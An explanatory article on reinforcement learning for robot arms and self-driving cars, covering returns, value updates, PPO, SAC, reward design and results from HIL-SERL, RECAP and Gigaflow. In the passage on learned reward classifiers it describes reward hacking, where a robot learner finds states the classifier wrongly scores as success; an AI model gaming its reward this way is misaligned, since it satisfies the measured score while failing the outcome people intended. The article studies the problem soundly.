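# Reinforcement learning and the reward problem in industrial robots and self-driving cars

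## How a machine learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to collect higher rewards later. Researchers apply the method to robot arms that assemble parts and to software that drives cars, because in both fields good performance is often easier to recognise than to program. For example, an engineer may struggle to write down the exact motions that seat a tight connector but can see at a glance whether it is in. Scoring results instead of programming the motions also creates the reward problem. Training increases whatever reward the machine receives, and the reward people choose and measure may be a poor stand-in for what they want.

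### A peg and a socket

In *SymmGrid* (Everett, Gunter and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm has to push a peg into a socket. The arm is a real Franka, a type that many research laboratories own. At each step the computer reads the *state*, which is what the machine senses at that moment. Here, the state consists of two small images from cameras on the wrist and the position, orientation and speed of the gripper. The computer then outputs an *action*, a small change in the gripper's position and orientation. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, here a neural network. It usually outputs probabilities for the possible actions, and the software draws one action from them, so the same state can lead to slightly different motions.

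In this set-up, the arm receives a *training reward* only when it succeeds, and each attempt ends when the peg is in or after 100 steps. Everett and colleagues started the training with 20 human demonstrations. The arm then needed an average of 18.5 minutes of practice before it succeeded every time in training.

What the policy learns to increase is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over one attempt, with later rewards counted for less:

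G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99. Inserting a peg at step 20 gives a return of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Inserting it at step 60 gives about 0.55, and a failed attempt gives 0. Training that raises the return therefore makes the robot quicker, although no term in the reward measures time.

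The effect appears on real hardware. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a discount of 0.97 and ten decisions a second to train a robot arm to insert a memory module into a motherboard. Their system, HIL-SERL, took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 seconds for a policy trained to copy human operators. The team attributes the difference to the discount.

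Discounting also determines how much reliability can be traded for speed, so choosing γ is part of choosing what to reward. With γ at 0.99, a policy that inserts the peg at step 20 but fails 30% of the time has an average return of 0.57. A policy that always succeeds at step 60 has a return of 0.55, so it ranks lower. With γ at 0.97, the faster policy needs to succeed only about 30% of the time to match the slower one's return. Few factory managers would accept either failure rate. Often the learner can achieve both speed and reliability, and the HIL-SERL policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials on the memory module.

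### How credit spreads backwards

A reward that comes only at the end leaves a puzzle: which of the earlier motions deserve the credit? Most methods answer it by learning a *value* for each state, written V(s), which estimates the return that the policy can expect from that state onwards. After every step the learner corrects its estimate:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The next state is s′, and the step size α (alpha) sets the size of each correction. The term in brackets is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state) minus the old one. If the result was better than expected, this term is positive and V(s) rises.

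A peg passes through three positions on its way into a hole: above the hole, touching the rim, and aligned with the hole, where one more push earns the reward of 1. All values start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. On the first successful attempt, the values of the first two positions don't change, because each leads to a position whose value is still zero. The aligned position's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. On the second success, the rim position's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.99 × 0.5 − 0], or about 0.25. The value of the position above the hole first rises on the third success.

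| | Above the hole | Touching the rim | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 success | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 2 successes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After 3 successes | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| After very many | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The effects of failure spread backward in the same way. If the peg jams at the rim on the fourth attempt and the attempt ends there with no reward, the value of that position drops from 0.50 to 0.25, and later attempts carry the effect back to the position above the hole. Credit moves back only one step per attempt in this simple version, so an insertion that takes 60 steps would need about 60 successes before its first motion gained any value. Practical algorithms speed this up, either by adding up the bracketed terms from many consecutive steps or by replaying stored experience repeatedly.

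### Two ways to improve a policy

Values say how promising a state is. The learner still has to change the policy, and two algorithms illustrate the main approaches.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it directly adjusts the policy network in the direction that should raise the return. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular methods of its kind. PPO runs the current policy and records a batch of experience. For each action in the batch, it then estimates an *advantage*, A, which is how much better the outcome was than the value of the state had predicted. The estimate is a weighted sum of the bracketed terms above. PPO then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative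 advantage less probable. It makes several passes over the batch, discards it, and collects a new one with the new policy.

Several passes over one batch can push the policy much too far, since the batch shows only how the old policy fared. PPO therefore limits what it can gain from each action. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The quantity that PPO maximises is the average, over the batch, of

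min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If the old policy chose a sideways nudge 10% of the time and the nudge worked out well, PPO gains by raising that figure to 12% and gains nothing by going further. The minimum keeps the full penalty in place for changes that make matters worse. Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 marks a random policy and 1 the best result. With clipping at 0.2 the average score was 0.82. Without any limit it was −0.39, dragged below zero by one task on which the trained policy did far worse than random motion.

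Soft actor-critic, or SAC, takes the other approach. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which one network, the actor, is the policy, and another, the critic, learns Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. SAC stores each step of experience as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It repeatedly draws a small random set of records and moves the critic's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, much as in the value update above. It then shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates. In practice SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of some actions, and the actor would then shift towards those actions.

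The "soft" in SAC refers to an extra term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Haarnoja and colleagues describe the aim as "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". A policy trained this way keeps trying alternatives and abandons only those that are clearly poor.

SAC can reuse old data because a record of a position, a motion and its result remains true whichever policy produced it. To estimate what would happen next, the critic uses the current actor's next action rather than the one an earlier version of the policy took. Researchers call such methods *off-policy*. PPO is *on-policy*. It calculates each adjustment as an average over the actions of the policy being trained, so a batch from last week's policy would give the wrong average. SAC needed 3 hours of practice to train a robot hand to turn a valve when the valve's position was supplied directly,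 while an earlier study had reported 7.4 hours with PPO. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but SAC's shorter time is consistent with its ability to reuse data. PPO's need for new data matters much less in a simulator, where more attempts require only computing time.

### Objective, reward and metric

Neither algorithm has access to what the designers want. Three things that people don't distinguish in everyday speech need separate names here, and the peg task has an example of each.

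The *intended objective* is what the designers and the people affected want the machine to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the peg, it might be to sit fully in its socket on every attempt, in a reasonable time and with neither part damaged. The *training reward* is the number that the learner receives. Everett and colleagues report that SERL, a software package for training real robot arms, calculates this number from the measured position of the gripper. The *evaluation metric* is the measure people use to judge the finished policy. Everett and colleagues counted successes in 50 attempts and the minutes of training needed to reach a given success rate.

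The reward and the objective can differ in ordinary ways. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward based on the gripper's position assumes the part is held rigidly. *PAKT* (2026), which uses a benchmark peg with about 2 mm of clearance, notes that the peg can shift slightly between the robot's fingers. A gripper in the right place with a peg at the wrong angle would satisfy such a reward but fail the objective. In the memory-module task, the difference was more deliberate. The HIL-SERL team counted an insertion as successful when the module was fully in its slot but not yet locked, because a locked module is harder to remove for the next attempt, although a computer's owner would want it locked. The team noted that an extra push could follow the learned motion, and checked the wider objective separately by assembling the whole motherboard and starting the computer.

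A good metric can reveal what the reward leaves out. *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that a simulation-trained policy completed nine out of nine real insertions, and it also records the peak contact force and completion time of each. The force measurements help distinguish a gentle insertion from a violent one, which a success rate alone cannot do.

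Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that any score for policies ranks them, and that a different score generally ranks them differently and so changes what the learner ends up doing. They write that a perfect learning algorithm is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing". Better algorithms do not close the gap between reward and objective, and may widen it, because they are better at finding whatever the reward favours.

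### Copying people instead

*Imitation learning* is one way to avoid writing a reward. It trains a policy to copy recorded human behaviour, using data that pairs each state with the action a person took in it. Training adjusts the network until its output matches those actions. However, the policy cannot distinguish good demonstrations from clumsy ones, and small errors lead it into states that no demonstrator visited, where it makes further errors.

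The HIL-SERL experiments compare imitation and reinforcement learning unusually directly. Luo and colleagues trained an imitation policy with the same number of practice episodes as their own method and aimed for a comparable number of human corrections. On the memory module task, the imitation policy succeeded in 29% of trials, against 100% for reinforcement learning. Across all the tasks, the averages were 49.7% and 100%. The team was testing its own system on research robots on a bench, so the gap may not be the same in other settings. Still, it is plausible that reinforcement learning did better because the reward led the policy to depart from what people had shown it.

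The balance is different in driving because recordings of human drivers are plentiful and practice crashes are unacceptable. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, observes that demonstrations can hardly cover every situation on the road, while reinforcement learning needs no human data but far more practice. Some researchers combine the two methods, training a policy first on recordings and then refining it with rewards. The robot experiments above also did this, starting from human demonstrations.

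### Finding the first success

When the HIL-SERL team removed both the demonstrations and the human corrections, success fell to 0% on all three tasks that they tested this way. This happened because the reward was *sparse*, meaning that it came only at the end of an attempt or on success. In *Q-OIL* (2026), for instance, an arm receives 1 when a pen lands in a bowl. Until the first success, every attempt earns zero, so every bracket in the value update is zero and the arm learns nothing. To reach that first success, the learner depends on *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. If random motion seated a peg once in 10,000 attempts of ten seconds each, the arm would take about 28 hours to succeed for the first time.

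A *dense reward* gives the machine a signal at every step. *Rainbow Deep Q-Learning with Kinematics-Aware Design* (2026) describes one for a peg-insertion task. The robot receives a small penalty at each step and a bonus for moving the peg closer to the hole. Within 3 cm of the hole, it also receives a bonus of 200 × (0.03 − d), where d is the distance in metres, so a peg 1 cm away adds 4 to the reward. The robot would receive that bonus again at the next step if it just held the peg there, so it matters that the designers made the bonus for completing the insertion outweigh the rest. Extra rewards like those for getting closer, which guide learning but are not part of the goal, are called reward shaping.

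Simulation helps with the same problem because a simulated arm can fail a million times overnight without breaking anything. However, no simulator matches the real machine exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the differences. The usual precaution is *domain randomisation*, in which the software draws new values for properties such as friction, mass, camera angle and lighting at each simulated attempt. Only a policy that copes with the whole range scores well, and with luck the real machine falls within that range. This method protects only against differences in the properties the designers thought to vary.

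Training in simulation can work very well for insertion. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes a policy that trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg and then succeeded in 95.0% of trials across eight new, real insertion tasks. The nine successes in nine attempts in *Potential-Field Action Representation* also support this, but they are weaker evidence because a policy with a true success rate of only 72% would succeed nine times in a row about one time in twenty. Some contacts remain hard to simulate. Everett and colleagues also had their arm move a soft crocheted ball, which rolled, slid and squashed under the fingers, and they doubt that the arm would have learned the same physics in a simulator.

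### What physical machines change

Training a real robot takes time, both for the attempts themselves and for the steps between them. *Event2Reward* (2026) compares ways of rewarding a robot arm after a fixed 30 minutes, including the time the robot spends returning to its starting position and the computer spends calculating the reward. Haarnoja and colleagues needed about 2 hours, or some 400 attempts, to teach a small four-legged robot to walk without simulation. Learning to turn the valve from camera images took 20 hours. Someone or something must also reset the scene before each new attempt, and SERL can train a second policy to do this.

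Mistakes can also cause physical damage, as when an untrained walking robot falls repeatedly. Luo and colleagues, the SERL team, warn that an arm whose motor controller is too stiff can bend the fragile pins of a circuit board, while one that is too yielding struggles to move the part into position quickly. Everett and colleagues kept every motion of their arm within a box-shaped region. Designers may also need to account for these risks in the reward. Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded their walking robot for forward speed, but found that they also had to penalise steep tilting and stretching the front legs under the body, because these most often led to falls after which a person had to set the robot upright.

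Finally, a simulator provides the peg's exact position, but a real machine has to measure it. Haarnoja and colleagues tracked the walking robot with a motion-capture system and fixed a small motor to the valve to read its angle. They used the motor's reading to compute the reward but did not give it to the policy. Where no such device will fit, a person can judge each attempt, as in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or a *reward model* can learn to produce the reward from images, sensor readings or human judgments. The HIL-SERL team trained one on roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure for a typical task. On the memory module, it was right 97% of the time. However, the model classifies every step of an attempt that may last 100 steps, and a single false success earns the same reward as a real one. The errors also may not stay random,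 because, as the SERL team notes, a learner that keeps raising its reward can find states that the model wrongly classifies as success. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the training reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective.

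## Reinforcement learning on industrial robots

An industrial arm can be trained on the real machine or in a simulator, and that choice largely determines where the reward comes from. On the real machine, the reward comes from a sensor, a learned model or a person, while in simulation it comes from the simulator's variables.

QT-Opt, a grasping system from 2018, learned from a lot of data collected on real robots. OpenAI trained the policy for its robot hand in simulation, and by 2019 the real hand could turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. More recent systems can learn a task on a real arm within hours, and some work on the kind of assembly done in factories.

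### Training on the real arm

HIL-SERL, the system that learned to insert the memory module, starts with training a classifier to provide the reward. An operator steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in every direction, and presses a button when the part is correctly in place. Images recorded at those moments count as successes and the rest as failures. Collecting roughly 1,200 images takes about five minutes, and the team adds more if the classifier makes mistakes. During practice, the classifier assigns each new set of camera images a reward of 1 for success or 0 otherwise. Its accuracy on test images was between 95% and 99%, depending on the task.

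For most tasks, the operator then records about 20 complete demonstrations, and the arm starts to practise. The operator watches and takes over for a few steps when the arm gets stuck or is about to reach a position it can't recover from. The software keeps the demonstrations and corrections in one store, and everything that happens during practice, including the corrections, in another. Each update draws half its records from each store, so a small number of human motions counts as much as hours of practice.

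The learning algorithm is off-policy, like SAC, so it can use all of these records. A correction gives the critic data on the outcome of a motion the policy might never have tried. The policy doesn't have to copy that motion, and it shifts towards a different one if practice turns up one with a higher estimated return. The imitation policies the team trained for comparison could only copy the corrections they received.

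Luo and colleagues recommend that the operator make short, specific corrections, frequently at first and less often as the policy improves. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the critic then overestimates its values and training can become unstable. The overestimation probably occurs because successes produced by the operator raise the critic's value estimates for the policy's own earlier motions.

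In tasks that involve grasping, the software adjusts the classifier's reward by subtracting a small amount whenever the gripper opens or closes, to discourage needless gripping. In another task, the robot has to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and a person provides the reward by scoring each attempt. The training log for that task contains 10,000 steps in attempts of 20 steps each, so someone judged about 500 attempts. Every attempt ran for the full two seconds, so discounting gave the robot no reason to strike sooner.

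The reinforcement-learning policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of the 12 tasks below. The table compares them with the imitation policies.

| Task | Training (hours) | Imitation success | Time per attempt, imitation / reinforcement learning (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory module | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Fit solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 / 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 / 6.7 |
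| Clip cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| IKEA shelf, side panel 1 | 2 | 77% | 6.5 / 2.7 |
| IKEA shelf, side panel 2 | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 / 2.4 |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 / 2.4 |
| Fit car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Hand object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 / 13.6 |
| Fit timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | not given |
| Flip object in pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 / 3.8 |

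The training times include resets, planned stops and computing. At ten steps a second, the 32,000 recorded steps for the memory module amount to about 53 minutes of motion in an hour and a half of training. The timing belt, which bends unpredictably while two arms thread it over pulleys, took 108,000 steps, or three hours of motion in six hours of training. The team also chained the three shelf policies together, allowing each up to two attempts, and assembled the whole shelf in all ten trials, while the imitation policies did so once.

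The results don't show that the robot would work faster than an assembly worker, although Luo and colleagues describe most of the cycle times as superhuman. The times in the table are for policies that learned from people steering a robot with a hand controller, which is slower and clumsier than working by hand.

Further tests suggest which tasks benefited from the corrections. The team gave the learner 200 demonstrations instead of 20 but no corrections during practice. Success fell to 48% on the memory module and 0% on the dashboard part, while flipping the object still worked every time. In the dashboard task, two arms have to grasp a part together, lift it and line up several pins. Without corrections, a learner may never complete all of those stages and earn its first reward, whereas the flip is a single quick motion.

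To investigate why the policies became so reliable, the team recorded where the gripper went during training on the memory module. The paths gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, while the imitation policy's paths were more scattered. The team then added random changes to the reinforcement learning policy's actions and checked how much the critic's estimates varied. They varied most inside the funnel, where a wrong motion does the most harm. The critic had learned to distinguish good motions from bad ones in the places the arm visited most often.

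The conditions were fairly controlled, with starting positions varying by between 2 and 8 cm in most tasks. The team showed policies coping with disturbances, such as a person forcing the gripper open or moving the motherboard during an insertion, but presented these as examples without counting successes. Each task needed its own classifier and its own training from scratch. The study has since appeared in the journal *Science Robotics*, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs.

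### Training in simulation

NVIDIA, the chip maker, used simulation to train policies for a UR10e, an industrial arm made by the Danish company Universal Robots. The arm has to find three gears, pick them up and push each onto its shaft. Existing software works out how to grasp a gear. NVIDIA trained one policy to move the arm to a given position and another to insert the gear, both with PPO, in a simulator that can run thousands of virtual arms at once. A conventional motion planner could have moved the arm, but the engineers used this simpler task to check and debug their training set-up before attempting insertion.

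For insertion, the reward at each step depends on the distance between the gear and the base of the shaft. For moving the arm, it depends on the distance between the gripper and its target. Both rewards also include penalties for abrupt or aggressive motion. These are dense rewards, computed entirely from variables in the simulator, without a camera or a person. NVIDIA does not state the weight of each term, although the weights determine how much rough motion can be offset by getting the gear closer.

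The simulator varied the starting position of the arm, the way the gear sat in the gripper, the size of the gear and the number of gears already in place. To prepare the policy for the real machine, it also varied the friction and damping in the joints and the settings of the motor controller, and added errors to the measurements the policy received. Those errors matter because the real arm relies on inexact position estimates from camera images.

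On the real arm, one image-recognition program picks out the gear parts in a colour image, and another combines the result with a depth image to estimate their position and orientation. The policy receives these estimates and the arm's joint angles. It outputs small changes to the joint angles 60 times a second, and a lower-level controller converts them into motor torques 500 times a second. This controller behaves somewhat like a spring, pulling the arm towards its target but yielding when a part meets resistance. Most industrial arms have stiff controllers that hold an exact position and can produce large forces if the gear is slightly off the shaft. Universal Robots had to provide direct control of the motor torques before the method could run on its arm.

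The policies had no further training after the transfer, so they received no reward on the real arm and could not learn from a jammed gear. By contrast, HIL-SERL's reward has to work on the real machine, which makes it harder to measure, but the policy can adapt to that particular arm's friction and looseness.

NVIDIA presents videos of the real arm at work and reports that the policies can handle gears in different positions and in any order. It gives no success rate or number of trials for the real arm, so the work shows that the transfer is possible but not how often it succeeds. The real insertion trials in *InsertAnything* are stronger evidence for training in simulation.

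### Improving a large pretrained policy

Both approaches produce a policy for one narrow task. Several companies instead build *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as a request for an espresso, and output robot motions. These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations of many tasks on many robots. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops such models, says that demonstrations easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but that it is very hard to make one succeed every time or work at human speed.

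Its answer is a method called RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used to improve a policy through practice. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with an operator who can take over, and a person then labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The software turns that label into a reward at each step:

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number
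- −1 at every other step

There is no discounting, so the return of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps before it ended. HIL-SERL's policies became faster because of the discount factor, but here the reward itself penalizes each step. The size of the failure penalty C matters for the same reason that γ did. At 50 motions a second, the robot can take 10,000 steps in the 200 seconds it has to fold a T-shirt. Unless C is at least about that large, a quick failure could have a higher return than a slow success.

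A separate network learns to predict the return from the camera images, which amounts to estimating how many steps remain. RECAP uses these predictions to calculate the advantage of each action over the next 50 steps, or about one second. Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take another 1,000 steps, and 50 steps later its prediction is 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made two seconds' worth of progress in one second. If a sleeve slips and the prediction rises to 1,050 instead, the advantage is −100.

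The software uses these figures to attach a written label to each recorded action, marking its advantage as positive or negative, and trains the policy to reproduce each action given its label. Clumsy actions stay in the data, but the policy learns to associate them with the negative label. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that went better than expected. Human corrections also always receive the positive label, on the assumption that experts correct well.

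The engineers also choose how good an action must be to count as positive. They usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the practice data pass it. The T-shirt policy was already reliable but slow, so for that task they let only about 10% pass, which favoured the fastest work.

Amin and colleagues compared the results with those of a policy that had trained on demonstrations of the task but had not yet practised it. Their main measure was successes per hour, which combines speed and reliability.

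| Task | Practice data | Change in successes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Up by 50% |
| Fold mixed laundry | 450 unaided attempts, 287 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 414 unaided attempts, 429 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Assemble boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Doubled |

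Failures on the mixed laundry and the espresso fell by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except mixed laundry, where the team tested one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt. In box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round of practice and rose only after the second. The trained robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

The success rates, like the reward, depend on human judgment. Raters score each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the team combines their scores into a single verdict. In one experiment, the team laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the original policy to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of practice, the policy met this standard 97% of the time. If the raters had ignored the collar, the reward would not have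 discouraged this mistake.

Amin and colleagues conclude from this experiment that practice can remove a specific mistake without corrections from an operator. But their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections among the data collected for the experiment. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for unaided practice.

The team also tried PPO on the T-shirt task with the same data and found that it barely improved on the starting policy. This is weak evidence about PPO in general, because PPO is an on-policy method and here had to learn from a fixed dataset. But it helps explain why a company with a limited number of real robots would look for an alternative.

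RECAP still needs people to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. It also updates the policy only between rounds of practice, which the team says is for convenience. One advantage, according to *Physical AI* (2026), is that engineers can test each new version on the robot before they rely on it.

### The successors of 2026

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence followed RECAP with RL tokens, a method for delicate work. The large model passes an additional output, the token, to a much smaller policy, and only the small policy learns from rewards. According to Physical Intelligence, a robot can therefore adapt to a precise task with minutes or hours of practice, while RECAP was designed for long tasks and large amounts of data.

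A month later, Physical Intelligence released a more general model. *π0.7* (2026) claims that this single model performs as well as versions fine-tuned for individual tasks. If independent tests confirm this, factory robots might need less practice on each new task.

Other researchers have pooled the experience of many robots. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a team including researchers from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots. The robots worked on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs that took three to five minutes. The reward was sparse, and people could intervene. As experience accumulated, the shared policy reached an average success rate of 95%, with the largest gains on the long tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to as many as 96 robots, without the additional expert control. Each robot practices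 for the same amount of time regardless of fleet size, so a larger fleet also gathers more experience in total.

With fleets of this size, labelling every attempt by hand becomes expensive. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) compares several systems that use a model for at least part of the labelling. One, SOAR, uses a vision-language model to filter the robot's attempts, and another calculates rewards from a prediction of how many steps remain. Such models also make errors. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that several of them give high rewards to failed attempts.

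### How far factories use it

The commercial appeal of these methods is their flexibility. Conventional assembly robots repeat fixed motions and depend on custom fixtures, which is economical when a factory makes the same product for years. Luo and colleagues see the most promise for reinforcement learning in factories that make many products in small numbers, where engineers would otherwise have to set up the line repeatedly.

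AgiBot makes the same argument for its own system. In November 2025 it announced that robots trained by reinforcement learning on real machines were working on a pilot production line with Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) relays the company's claims that the robots learn a new skill in tens of minutes, cope with variations in the position and size of parts, and complete 100% of their tasks over extended operation.

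Training in tens of minutes would be plausible for a simple insertion. AgiBot's chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, led the HIL-SERL project. The quickest HIL-SERL tasks took an hour to learn, but Everett and colleagues' arm learned to insert a peg in less than 20 minutes. The claim of 100% completion is much harder to assess. The account doesn't include the number of parts, hours of operation or human interventions, a statement from Longcheer, or the source of the reward. A factory manager would learn much more about a production line from a perfect record over 200,000 insertions than from one over 200.

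The announcement describes the pilot as AgiBot's own first use of the technique on an active line, without claiming an industry first, and elsewhere refers to "near-production conditions". In the same month, Physical Intelligence reported that RECAP-trained robots had assembled boxes in a factory for real packaging.

The box project is better documented, although its figures also come from the developer. The team collected its practice data from three robots at the site where they worked. A robot had ten minutes to fold a flat sheet of cardboard into a box, label it and place it in a crate. By the end, it folded and labelled the box about 90% of the time, and most failures happened because time ran out. The robot also sometimes failed to place the finished box in the crate.

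Access to the technology is widening. Universal Robots offers early access to the torque control that NVIDIA's method needs, and in October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. Neither step shows how many factories use policies trained by reinforcement learning in regular production. At the success rate measured in the box project, a factory would still need someone available to deal with roughly one box in ten.

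## Reinforcement learning for self-driving cars

Because practice crashes on public roads are unacceptable, developers train driving policies mainly in simulation or from recordings of human drivers. They may then use rewards to improve a policy learned from recordings.

### Why cars rarely practise on public roads

The first stage of learning is the most dangerous. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, describes a simulator called Gigaflow and shows how slowly a policy trained from scratch becomes safe. In one test, cars in several motorway lanes had to merge into one to pass an obstruction. After 100 million steps, or almost a year of continuous driving, the simulated cars still left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion steps, or about 3 million km, they still couldn't merge reliably from the left lane.

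Crashes are also too rare to learn from safely. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to figures that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite. A policy that drove as well as they do would almost never receive a penalty for crashing, and a worse policy could learn from more crashes only by causing them.

The British company Wayve trained a real car by trial and error in 2018, on a private road with a safety driver at the controls. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) describe a policy that started with random parameters, received one camera image at a time, and learned to follow a lane in a handful of attempts. All the practice and learning took place on the car. NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* reports that Wayve first tested learning algorithms in a simple simulator, and that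 the algorithm settings it found there also worked on the real car.

The car was rewarded for the distance it travelled before the safety driver took over. At each step it received a reward based on its speed, so the rewards added up to the distance. The attempt ended when the driver touched the brake, throttle or steering wheel or pressed the emergency stop. Ignoring discounting, a car moving at 3 metres a second would receive a total reward of 30 if the driver took over after 10 seconds and 180 if the driver took over after a minute. A takeover needed no separate penalty because it cut off all further reward.

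This made the driver's judgement part of the reward. A nervous driver would end an attempt that a relaxed one would let continue, and a jerky ride would earn full reward if the driver put up with it. Kendall and colleagues call the experiment the first demonstration of a deep reinforcement learning agent driving a real car. The car learned to stay in its lane, which is a small part of driving. In December 2019, Wayve (2019) described work that focused on copying human drivers instead.

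### Simulated traffic in Gigaflow

Training in a simulator avoids the danger of learning on real roads, but the simulator needs other road users. Scripted cars behave too predictably, and cars that replay recordings can't respond to what the learner does. *Self-play* avoids both problems by controlling the other cars with copies of the policy being trained, so the traffic improves as the policy does.

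Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world contains up to 150 road users on one of eight maps, which the software stretches, shears and flips to create 128 variants. The road users start at random places and have to reach random destinations, often via several waypoints. One network controls all of them, from pedestrians to lorries, and learns from all their experience.

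The simulator gives the policy the car's speed and position in its lane, the shape of the nearby road, the stop lines and traffic lights, and the size, position and velocity of up to 20 of the nearest road users. The policy doesn't process camera images, and it has no information about where the other road users are going. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

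The team trained the policy with PPO but filtered the training data. Most driving goes much as the value network predicts, so the advantage of most actions is close to zero. Gigaflow discards these steps, about 80% of the total, and trains on the rest. This more than doubled the training speed. In a smaller experiment without the filter, the policy levelled off at a lower score, and up to 5% of the cars failed to reach their destinations in time.

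The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The team estimated that the computing cost less than $5 per million km, which would put the total under $8,000.

### The reward and its random weights

The Gigaflow reward has nine terms, but the table splits one of them into two lane rewards. The weight of most terms varies from one simulated driver to the next. The last column gives the settings the team later used for a long test of cautious driving.

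| Term | When it applies | Weight in training | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for coming within 2 to 12 m of a waypoint, or of the final destination at under 3 m/s | Fixed at 1 | 1, within 10 m |
| Collision | Penalty for hitting a road user, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Off-road | Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Comfort | Penalty at each step for each limit exceeded: forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, or abrupt changes in either | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
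| Lane direction | Small reward for driving parallel to the lane, penalty for facing the wrong way, with an optional extra penalty that grows with speed | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Lane centre | Reward for staying near a preferred line up to 0.5 m either side of the centre, penalty for straying from it | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.00375, on the centre |
| Forward motion | Reward for moving along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | Fixed at 0.0025 per second | 0.0025 |
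| Reversing | Penalty for each second spent in reverse | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Stop line | Penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Time | Penalty for each second, except when stationary | Fixed at 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

The software draws each driver's weights at random at the start of an attempt. If two drivers hit another car at 10 m/s, one with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point and one with a weight of 3 loses 4 points. Some drivers have almost no reason to stop at a red light unless they might hit something, and a few will drive against the traffic.

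The policy receives its own reward weights as an input, so a single network learns the whole range of driving styles. It doesn't receive other cars' weights, so it has to handle nearby cars that may drive carefully or recklessly. After training, engineers can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network. If they lower the red-light weight, for example, the car becomes more likely to run red lights.

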